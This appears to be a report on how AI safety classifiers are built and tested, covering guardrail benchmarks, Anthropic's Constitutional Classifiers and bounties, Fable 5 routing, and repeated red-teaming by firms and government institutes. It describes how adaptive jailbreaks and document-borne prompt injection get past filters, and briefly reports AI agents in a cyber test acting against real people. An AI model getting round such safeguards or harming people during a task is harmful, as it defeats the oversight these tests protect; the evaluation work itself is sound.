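Where dangerous knowledge remains in the model, an input classifier may still block the request. A rule turns the classifier's score into a decision. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, write the rule for a request P as

d(P) = 1 if s(P) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where s(P) is the score, τ is a threshold that the operator chooses, and 1 means that the system blocks the request.

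Their own filter asks a language model to grade how malicious a request is from 0 to 9. It ignores the digit that the model writes and takes an average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gives each one. Call this average s⁺. A second question, about how harmless the request is, produces s⁻ in the same way. With the default settings, the final score is

s = ½s⁺ + ½(9 − s⁻).

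If s⁺ is 7 and s⁻ is 4, the score is 6. A threshold of 5 would block this request and a threshold of 7 would let it through.

The scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. A nurse and a poisoner may ask the same question about a fatal dose, and no threshold can separate identical texts. Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful requests but also blocks more legitimate ones. To reduce both errors at once, the developer needs a better score or more information about who is asking.

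Zhang and colleagues aimed to minimise the sum of the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks. This gives a percentage point of either the same weight, which is reasonable for comparing filters but a poor way to choose a threshold for a real service, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the others.

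| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate requests | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

Of about 595 flagged requests, only 95 are harmful, or 16%, even though the filter wrongly flags only one legitimate request in 2,000. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would flag 9,500 of them and about 495 legitimate ones, and 95% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends on how many harmful requests users send as well as on the filter.

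Now suppose that the operator lowers the threshold so that detection rises to 99% and false alarms rise to 1%. With 100 harmful requests, the filter catches four more of them and blocks about 9,500 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what each error costs. If M is the cost of a miss, F is the cost of a false refusal, and p is the probability that a particular request is harmful, blocking it is the better choice when

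p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the operator should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A false refusal may do much more harm in military use than on a public service, because it can also lead to deaths. This calculation requires a score that corresponds to a real probability, and many classifier scores do not.

### Ten filters on old and new prompts

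These calculations assume that the operator knows the filter's error rates. Developers usually estimate these rates on published collections of prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) examined how well such estimates carry over to new prompts, using ten publicly available guardrail models, most of them from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the research institute Allen AI. Each model judged 1,445 prompts in 21 attack categories once. A correct filter would have refused 935 and allowed 510. Most of the 1,445 prompts came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 for the study.

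Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by Allen AI's WildGuard-7B at 82.8% and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B at 81.0%. The other seven scored between 38.0% and 62.4%. Nearly two thirds of the prompts were harmful, so a program that refused every prompt would have scored 64.7%, higher than any of the other seven.

Even the top-scoring filter, Qwen3Guard-8B, would mostly raise false alarms on an ordinary service. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would flag about 88,000 legitimate requests and 82 harmful ones in the million requests described above, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

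Young's most widely noted result is that every model scored lower on new prompts than on public ones, by at least 6.5 percentage points. Qwen3Guard-8B fell 57.2 points, from 91.0% on the 1,300 public prompts to 33.8% on the 145 new ones.

Part of this fall comes from the mix of prompts. The public set includes 500 harmless prompts, which most filters handle well, and the new set includes only ten. A fairer comparison uses harmful prompts alone. The paper does not give those figures, but its totals narrow them to the ranges in this table. Exact figures would require knowing how each filter judged the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

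| Guardrail model | Harmless prompts judged correctly | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 92% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 88% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 64% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 66% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 94% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
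| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 90% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 96% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 97% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three best filters got much worse on new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B did not, despite a reported fall of 26.2 points. It missed nearly four fifths of harmful prompts whether or not the prompts were new. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B may suit services that expect new attacks, since their scores fell least. This advice seems doubtful because, although both caught about half of the new harmful prompts, they also flagged more than a third of the harmless ones as harmful, which would make them unusable for most purposes.

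One explanation for the fall is contamination, meaning that test prompts, or close copies, were already in a model's training data. The model may then recognise a prompt without having learned what makes it harmful. One of the public collections contains jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, so the developers of later filters had time to include them. But Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination. The filters may have learned the typical style of public test prompts without seeing these ones, or the new prompts may be harder. Testing the filters on newly written prompts in the old style would help to distinguish these possibilities. If a filter handled them as well as the published ones, memorisation would be an unlikely explanation.

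The distinction matters less to a buyer, because in each case the published score does not predict performance on requests unlike the published ones.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. With 145 prompts, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, and some categories contain only ten prompts. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to be difficult, and another author might have written easier ones. All are single messages in English. The study also leaves out commercial filters from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose terms restrict this kind of testing.

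Some of the labels are debatable too. Young reports almost perfect agreement among the people who labelled the new prompts, but the attacks include a question about how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. Many people would want a model to answer that. Wrong labels could explain some of Qwen3Guard-8B's fall, but they could explain all of it only if more than 80 of the 135 new prompts labelled harmful deserved an answer, which is hard to believe.

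The paper also contains inconsistencies, such as giving the miss rate of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as 12.5% in one place and about 50% in another. Perhaps some calculations leave out replies that the testing software could not read as a verdict. A single-author study with such discrepancies needs replication before anyone relies on its exact numbers.

Filters can also fail by giving no readable verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B wrote an ordinary answer instead in 13.6% of cases, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of these answers were harmful, and Young warns that a filter could become a source of harmful text. Users typically never see the filter's output, so the greater practical danger is how the surrounding software handles a missing verdict. It may let a harmful request through without anyone noticing, or block a legitimate one.

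Small changes in set-up can affect accuracy as much as the choice of filter. When Young reworded the standing instructions given to five of the models, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A customer who edits those instructions may therefore get a much weaker filter than the one in the published test.

The filters also tended to fail on the same prompts. On 291 prompts, at least seven of the ten filters were wrong. If their failures on harmful prompts had been independent, their individual error rates would have produced only about 140 such cases. Shared weaknesses like this limit what combining filters can achieve.

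Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, found a similar drop in a smaller experiment that avoids one of the difficulties in Young's. They took 100 unsafe requests and produced three altered versions of each, using kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training data for Meta's LlamaGuard-8B filter. The filter caught 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three altered sets. Because the underlying requests were the same, harder subjects or doubtful labels cannot explain the difference. However, the experiment tested only one filter, and each percentage is based on 100 prompts.

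### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Both experiments used fixed test sets, in which the testers write every prompt before the test begins. A fixed set takes little effort to run and is repeatable, so it is useful for comparing two filters or checking whether an update has broken something. It is also the natural way to measure false refusals, since legitimate users are not trying to get past the filter. But a fixed set loses value once it is public, because developers can train on it or tune their thresholds until the score looks good.

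In an adaptive test, the attacker can base each request on the replies so far. Zhang and colleagues describe such a test as a series of rounds up to a limit. Some attackers see only the system's answers, while others can also examine the model's internal numbers. A published result should therefore state the attacker's access as well as the number of rounds. Ten rounds by an automated program and a month of work by specialists are both adaptive tests, but their success rates may be very different.

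If a filter fails on a fixed set of prompts, a real attacker who tries the same prompts will succeed, but a pass shows only that the filter stops those prompts. Passing an adaptive test rules out more attacks, though a better attacker may still succeed where the testers gave up.

Researchers who propose a filter often run the adaptive test themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did, and report strong results, but they have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for a weakness. In October 2025, researchers from several leading laboratories reported that adaptive attacks had got past twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original tests. A low attack success rate reported by a defence's own inventors is therefore weak evidence until outsiders have tested the defence with adaptive attacks.

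Defenders can also adapt. Yang and colleagues built a small filter that looks for requests unlike those in its training data and updates itself when it finds one. On their test data, it recognised 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks and typically reached its best performance against a new kind of attack after only two update steps, while handling familiar prompts about as well as before. But unusual requests can be legitimate, particularly from specialists, so someone must check what the filter learns from live traffic. On a classified network, the customer would probably have to do this and repeat the tests after each update.

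## Laboratory tests of layered safeguards

Tests of single filters don't show how well several layers of safeguards work together. Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such combinations. Its system, Constitutional Classifiers, adds filters to Claude to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on the original version, deals mainly with stopping universal jailbreaks, which work across many different questions. An amateur trying to make such a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not tell which answers were wrong, so a trick that worked only once would be of little use.

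### From written rules to trained filters

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary English, separate from the document of general principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude itself. The rules specify content to block, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Without the list of allowed content, the filters would block far too much harmless material.

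Anthropic's researchers turned the rules into training data using a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse. It wrote questions in every category, then harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed any answers that were refusals. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they used a model to invent new attacks. They added harmless material from contractors and trained two language models on the whole collection, one to classify inputs and one to classify outputs.

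If a new kind of misuse appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters without changing Claude. But how well this works depends on how closely the generated examples resemble what people later ask.

The input classifier scores the whole request. The output classifier scores the answer while Claude is still writing it. After each token x_t, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful,

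p_t = p(y = 1 | x₁, …, x_t),

where y = 1 means harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as p_t exceeds a threshold. Users see the text as it appears, so the system cannot take back what it has already shown, and one high score ends the answer for good. To match this, the researchers gradually replaced p_t during training with the highest score so far.

### Thousands of hours against a prototype

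Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it earned at least half as many points on a checklist of key details as answers from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours over two months. Because the 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

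None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

The prototype was far too strict to use because it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The test showed that filters can make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but it did not show whether filters lenient enough for practical use would do so.

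The grading also had faults. Many of the best-scoring answers were long or only loosely related to the question, and the researchers think the scores greatly overstated their usefulness. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a software error that let some text through after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic left this report out of the results because the classifier had worked, though a customer might count it because the faulty software was part of the system.

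The researchers later replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against different combinations of layers.

| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time, probably because participants had often reworded a question until it no longer asked for anything dangerous. Refusal training made little difference. The input classifier stopped six in seven of the remaining attacks. The output classifier missed 25% of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Calculating the combined reliability of layered defences requires this kind of miss rate, measured on attacks that earlier layers failed to stop.

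### A version that people could use

Anthropic next built a system that needed less computing power, covered only chemical weapons, and used a smaller model for the classifiers. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The researchers had discarded prompts that failed even against a model with no safeguards, so the 86% is not a typical failure rate for Claude.

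In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. When the researchers applied the same methods to the wider rules on all four types of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The new filters also raised the cost of running Claude by 23.7%.

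The 2025 paper's two best-known results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the version with few refusals had been tested only with automated prompts.

From February 3 to 10, 2025, a public challenge let anyone try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

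One universal jailbreak in 300,000 exchanges is more dangerous than the low rate suggests, because whoever finds such a method can reuse it or share it. The strict prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort. The questions and grading differed, but the contrast is what one would expect if much of the prototype's strength came from refusing so often.

Anthropic points out that the challenge made an attacker's task easier in two ways. An automatic grader showed entrants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its public service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them once it knew of a weakness.

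### Judging an answer together with its question

The same sentence can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it answers. "Heat the mixture slowly and keep a window open" could be advice about glue or about a poison gas, and a filter that receives only the answer can't reliably tell which. Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 successor. This classifier scores the request first, then each new piece of the answer together with the request.

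This design was more robust than separate filters but needed 50% more computation, so the researchers put a filter that uses less computation in front of it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the arrangement to escalating a case to a manager. The first filter only selects exchanges for a closer look and cannot refuse them, so the developer can set it to flag many exchanges without annoying users.

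In the final system, the cheap filter is an activation probe. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the list of internal numbers that Claude has already produced while processing the text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same squeezing function as before. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not raise an alarm. Using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as an example, they estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

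When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system decides on a weighted sum of the two scores before squeezing:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

The probe's score and the classifier's score both count, so the classifier cannot override the probe on its own. The probe and the classifier tended to miss different attacks, more so than two classifiers did, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone.

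Anthropic ran this system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting December 1, 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent on.

### What changed in the successor

The red teaming again used paid volunteers, who this time had to get answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer passed if it earned at least half the checklist points of an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack that produced passing answers to all eight against the final system. The paper's abstract describes the standard as answers "comparable in detail to an undefended model", but this test required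 only half the detail, which makes the failure to find such an attack somewhat stronger evidence for the safeguards. However, an attack that produced five complete answers would not count as high-risk, although five could be enough for someone who already knows the rest.

| System | Computation, relative to separate filters | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
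| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier alone does, a saving that is easy to verify. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

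Most of the fall in refusals seems to have come from better models and tuning rather than from the cascade. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but when its researchers rebuilt the old design with newer models for this study, its rate was only 0.073%.

The evidence on robustness is weaker still, because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no better than separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for separate filters, which is better evidence of progress. Even this comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the prizes and replaced four of the eight questions along the way.

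According to a footnote in the paper, volunteers found no universal jailbreak of the system that used a small classifier followed by a larger one, but experts working outside the bounty programme found some with a great deal of effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore provides little evidence about what a well-equipped opponent could do. The published result for the final system comes from a bounty, so it has the same limitation.

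Attackers who get past the safeguards may receive worse answers. Two attacks on the older design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gives some protection against amateurs, who cannot spot the errors. The gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a third attack that reduces accuracy less.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

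When a cascade blocks a harmless request, the user gets no answer. Anthropic changed this with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as the same weights in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of advanced language models, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

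Routing changes the threshold a developer should set. In the earlier example, a miss was 99 times as bad as a false refusal, which put the threshold at a 1% chance of harm. If a decent answer from a weaker model makes a false refusal only a fifth as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.2%, so the developer can divert many more doubtful requests while causing users the same total harm. The calculation assumes that the weaker model gives a malicious user no dangerous help. Any help it gives reduces the benefit of diverting the request.

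Anthropic diverted a great many of Fable's requests to a weaker model. It set the classifiers to also catch requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" wider than for any earlier model. The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and the system passed the question to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

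The rate also varies widely between kinds of work, though it averages under 5%. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog that summarises the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. A specialist whose subject is close to a forbidden one may therefore be using the weaker model much of the time.

Because the rules were written down, Anthropic could reduce these errors fairly quickly. In August, it rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design were still sent to the weaker model, so Fable remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

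At launch, Fable's safeguard on language-model development was meant to lower the quality of answers without the user's knowledge. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers objected strongly, and that within two days Anthropic apologised and made the switch to weaker answers visible. For an intelligence analyst, a secretly weakened answer could be more harmful than a refusal, because the analyst would have no reason to check it.

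The current Fable 5.2 also uses routing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check files, search results and everything else the model reads, so a document can cause a switch even when the user's question is innocent. Customers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up the weaker model themselves. Until they do, a flagged request stops, which could leave a task half finished in a planning tool that runs many steps without supervision.

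### Outside tests of Fable 5

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack Fable's cybersecurity safeguards before and around its launch. SC Media reports that a public bounty brought in about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They produced two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal one. One outside partner tried 30 published jailbreak techniques on single requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none. Other partners had a handful of successes. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in the short time it had, but had not completed one.

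*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern with automated attacks. The researchers made hundreds of thousands of attempts across 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and had three other models vote on every apparent success. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Requests disguised in a fixed way almost never succeeded. Most successes came from adaptive attacks, so the test with 30 published techniques gives too favourable a picture on its own.

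The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers several developers, concludes that for certain kinds of request, the best-protected models take longer and more sophisticated attacks to break than other models do, but that vulnerabilities remain.

In the most consequential test, Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable became available again on July 1.

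In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. In its view, Amazon's researchers obtained output that the safeguards block as a safety margin, but nothing dangerous. Anthropic trained another classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms on routine programming. The company says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considers both extraordinarily strong.

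The comparison with weaker models is a good argument that others can check. But every user lost access to the model for almost three weeks because of a bypass that may have given attackers nothing new. A safeguard failure can seriously disrupt an organisation that depends on one model, even if attackers gain nothing from it.

The count of jailbreaks also depends on how the term is defined. Soon after the launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company has since drafted a severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak gets the lowest rating if existing tools can do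 the same thing, so its rating could fall within a year as those tools improve.

### Users and data outside the tests

Nearly all this evidence concerns weapons and hacking, where the subject of a request is a fairly good sign of danger. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who receives them. Many military disputes are instead about the user's authority, which the text of a request may not show.

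Anthropic meets this difficulty in cybersecurity, where attackers and professional testers do much of the same work. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Its classifiers cannot determine this, so Fable blocks the riskier tasks for everyone, and a separate programme gives approved organisations a less restricted model. This helps little when an authorised user's purpose is in dispute, because that user has already been approved. None of the published tests included such a user.

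The false-refusal rates are also hard to apply to intelligence work. Anthropic measured them on its own public traffic and set its thresholds with a public collection of chat logs. The tests used no classified documents. An analyst who studies a foreign chemical-weapons programme routinely asks about forbidden subjects, and the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. An intelligence unit should expect far more than 0.05% of its requests to be blocked, though nobody has published a figure for such use.

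Anthropic also chose the questions, wrote the checklists and decided which reports counted. It has published several results that weaken its case, including the public challenge it lost and the footnote about outside experts, and this makes its other results more believable. But its staff knew when the tests were happening, which they wouldn't know in a covert government test.

The 2025 and January 2026 tests used set questions in a chat, so they did not measure how the filters perform when Claude works for hours with tools and documents. Anthropic tested longer tasks with Fable, but for those it also relies on later review, and it keeps all traffic from Fable and Mythos for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. In the classified cloud, the Pentagon or its hosts would have to do that review.

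## Continuous adversarial testing

Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers at least twice in the model's first three months, so the tests from its launch describe an earlier version of the system. An unchanged safeguard can also become weaker in practice, because attackers keep learning. Developers and governments therefore repeat red teaming while a model is in service, and again when its safeguards or tools change.

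### The testing cycle

The organisers first decide whom they are defending against and what they must prevent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three cybersecurity disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar break-in at international banks. Attacks like these take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so OpenAI concentrates more on universal jailbreaks than on tricks that work for one task.

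A military customer would need a different list of forbidden outcomes. For the fuel-ordering assistant, one might be that text in a supplier's email changes an order without the officer noticing. Until someone writes down these outcomes, testers can disagree about whether a result was a failure.

The organisers then choose the testers and decide how long they have and what they may see. People are better at thinking of new kinds of attack, while programs can try huge numbers of variations. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its outside testers had "grey-box" access, meaning they could see some of the system's internals, such as the classifiers' verdicts and the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. Real attackers see only the answers and refusals, so grey-box testing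 should find weaknesses sooner, but nobody knows how many hours of ordinary attack are equivalent to an hour of grey-box testing.

The next step is grading, because an answer that breaks the rules may still be useless. OpenAI checks whether a jailbreak works on several forbidden requests, then whether the jailbroken model remains competent. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. With the safeguards on, the model still solved 10.0% of the tasks under the same attack. After OpenAI added further safeguards and repeated the test, it solved none.

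That zero applies to one attack. Developers also need to test a fix on legitimate work, since the easiest way to stop an attack is to refuse more. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next large model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

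Testers keep old attacks and run them against every later version, which software engineers call regression testing. Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI retried earlier cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them, and none produced a working exploit on its benchmark. New searches found other jailbreaks that obtained help with exploits. OpenAI took measures against these too and continued testing.

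After release, the developer monitors live traffic for attacks that the testers missed, but monitoring misses some too. On deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. Developers can also use logs to check other people's claims. After the disputed Fable jailbreak, Anthropic found that some of the hacker's examples had not come from Fable, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek. The company also searched recent usage for successful attacks and said it had found none that produced truly dangerous content.

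The cycle starts again whenever somebody changes the model, its settings or its tools. In a comparison of 15 models, Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast was associated with a fall of almost 45 percentage points in the success rate of attacks spread over several messages. A customer who switched the mode off to save time would lose that protection, perhaps without knowing. Customers also cannot assume that a more capable model will be harder to attack. The AI Security Institute compared general ability with resistance to attack across a range of models and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097, so differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance).

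### Why one test before release is not enough

In spring 2026, the Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the Institute could not verify how well the final safeguards worked. The system released to the public therefore differed from the one the Institute had tested. It was probably safer, but the only evidence for that came from OpenAI.

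New attack methods also appear after a model is released. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that last tested its safeguards in January would not know how well they withstand this technique.

When a guardrail fails on a public service, the developer can retrain a classifier and install it for everyone at once. This is much harder on a closed network. Someone there has to notice the failure, and the developer cannot help with that if it cannot read the logs. The prompt that caused the failure may be classified, so an official may have to approve a description of it for the developer's engineers. The engineers then have to reproduce the failure on their own copy of the system and fix it. The customer must bring the fix onto the network and test it before putting it into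 service, and the flaw can be exploited until then.

The closest published evidence concerns open-weight models. The AI Security Institute points out that developers can't patch jailbreaks in these models because they no longer host the weights. Administrators of a classified network, by contrast, can replace every copy they control. They also know who their users are, so a jailbreak that circulates on the internet is less useful there. But outsiders without an account can still plant instructions in a document that the model will later read. If the classified model resembles a public one, they can practise on the public one first.

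### Who does the testing

A developer's own team has the best access and can begin before anyone outside knows that a model exists. It can also repeat a search every night at little extra cost. Better access can make a large difference. In tests of Astra, four private firms with grey-box access found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, while OpenAI's internal searches, with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new ones. However, the team works for a company that wants to release the model, and the company's managers decide when to stop looking and how serious a finding is.

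Bounties attract people the developer would not have thought to hire, and the developer pays only for successful attacks. But someone who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep or sell it, and a skilled tester may not enter if the chance of a prize is small. A bounty with no winner might therefore mean that the safeguards are strong or that the prize was too low. The results of the thousands of hours of red teaming behind Constitutional Classifiers are ambiguous in the same way.

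Contractors get paid whether or not they find anything, so they can spend weeks on an unpromising idea. OpenAI has used the same firms for several launches and says they build up knowledge of its policies and systems. This familiarity saves time, but it may lead them to look in the same places again. For GPT-5.6, four firms worked for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. Contractors also depend on the developer for their next contract, so they have some reason not to embarrass it.

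Government evaluators have no product to sell. The best known is Britain's institute, which in April was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. News Times puts the institute's government funding at £360 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

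On May 5, 2026, CAISI, part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The new agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

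Testing a model without safeguards measures what an attacker would gain if the safeguards failed, which determines how strong they need to be. It doesn't show whether the safeguards work, so evaluators also need to test the complete system. OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its biological safeguards and models with some guardrails removed, and switched off particular defences on request so that the testers could examine the others separately.

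This access depends on the developers' cooperation, and it can lapse. In August 2026, the Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that allowed most testing to resume around the start of October. Anthropic also paused some external cyber evaluations, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company withheld its newest model from the British testers before release. A safety programme that relies on government testing needs a plan for periods when that testing is unavailable.

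### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The Institute measures a safeguard's strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. As of its December 2025 report, it had found one for every system it had tested.

| What the Institute compared | Less resistant system or subject | More resistant system or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
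| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
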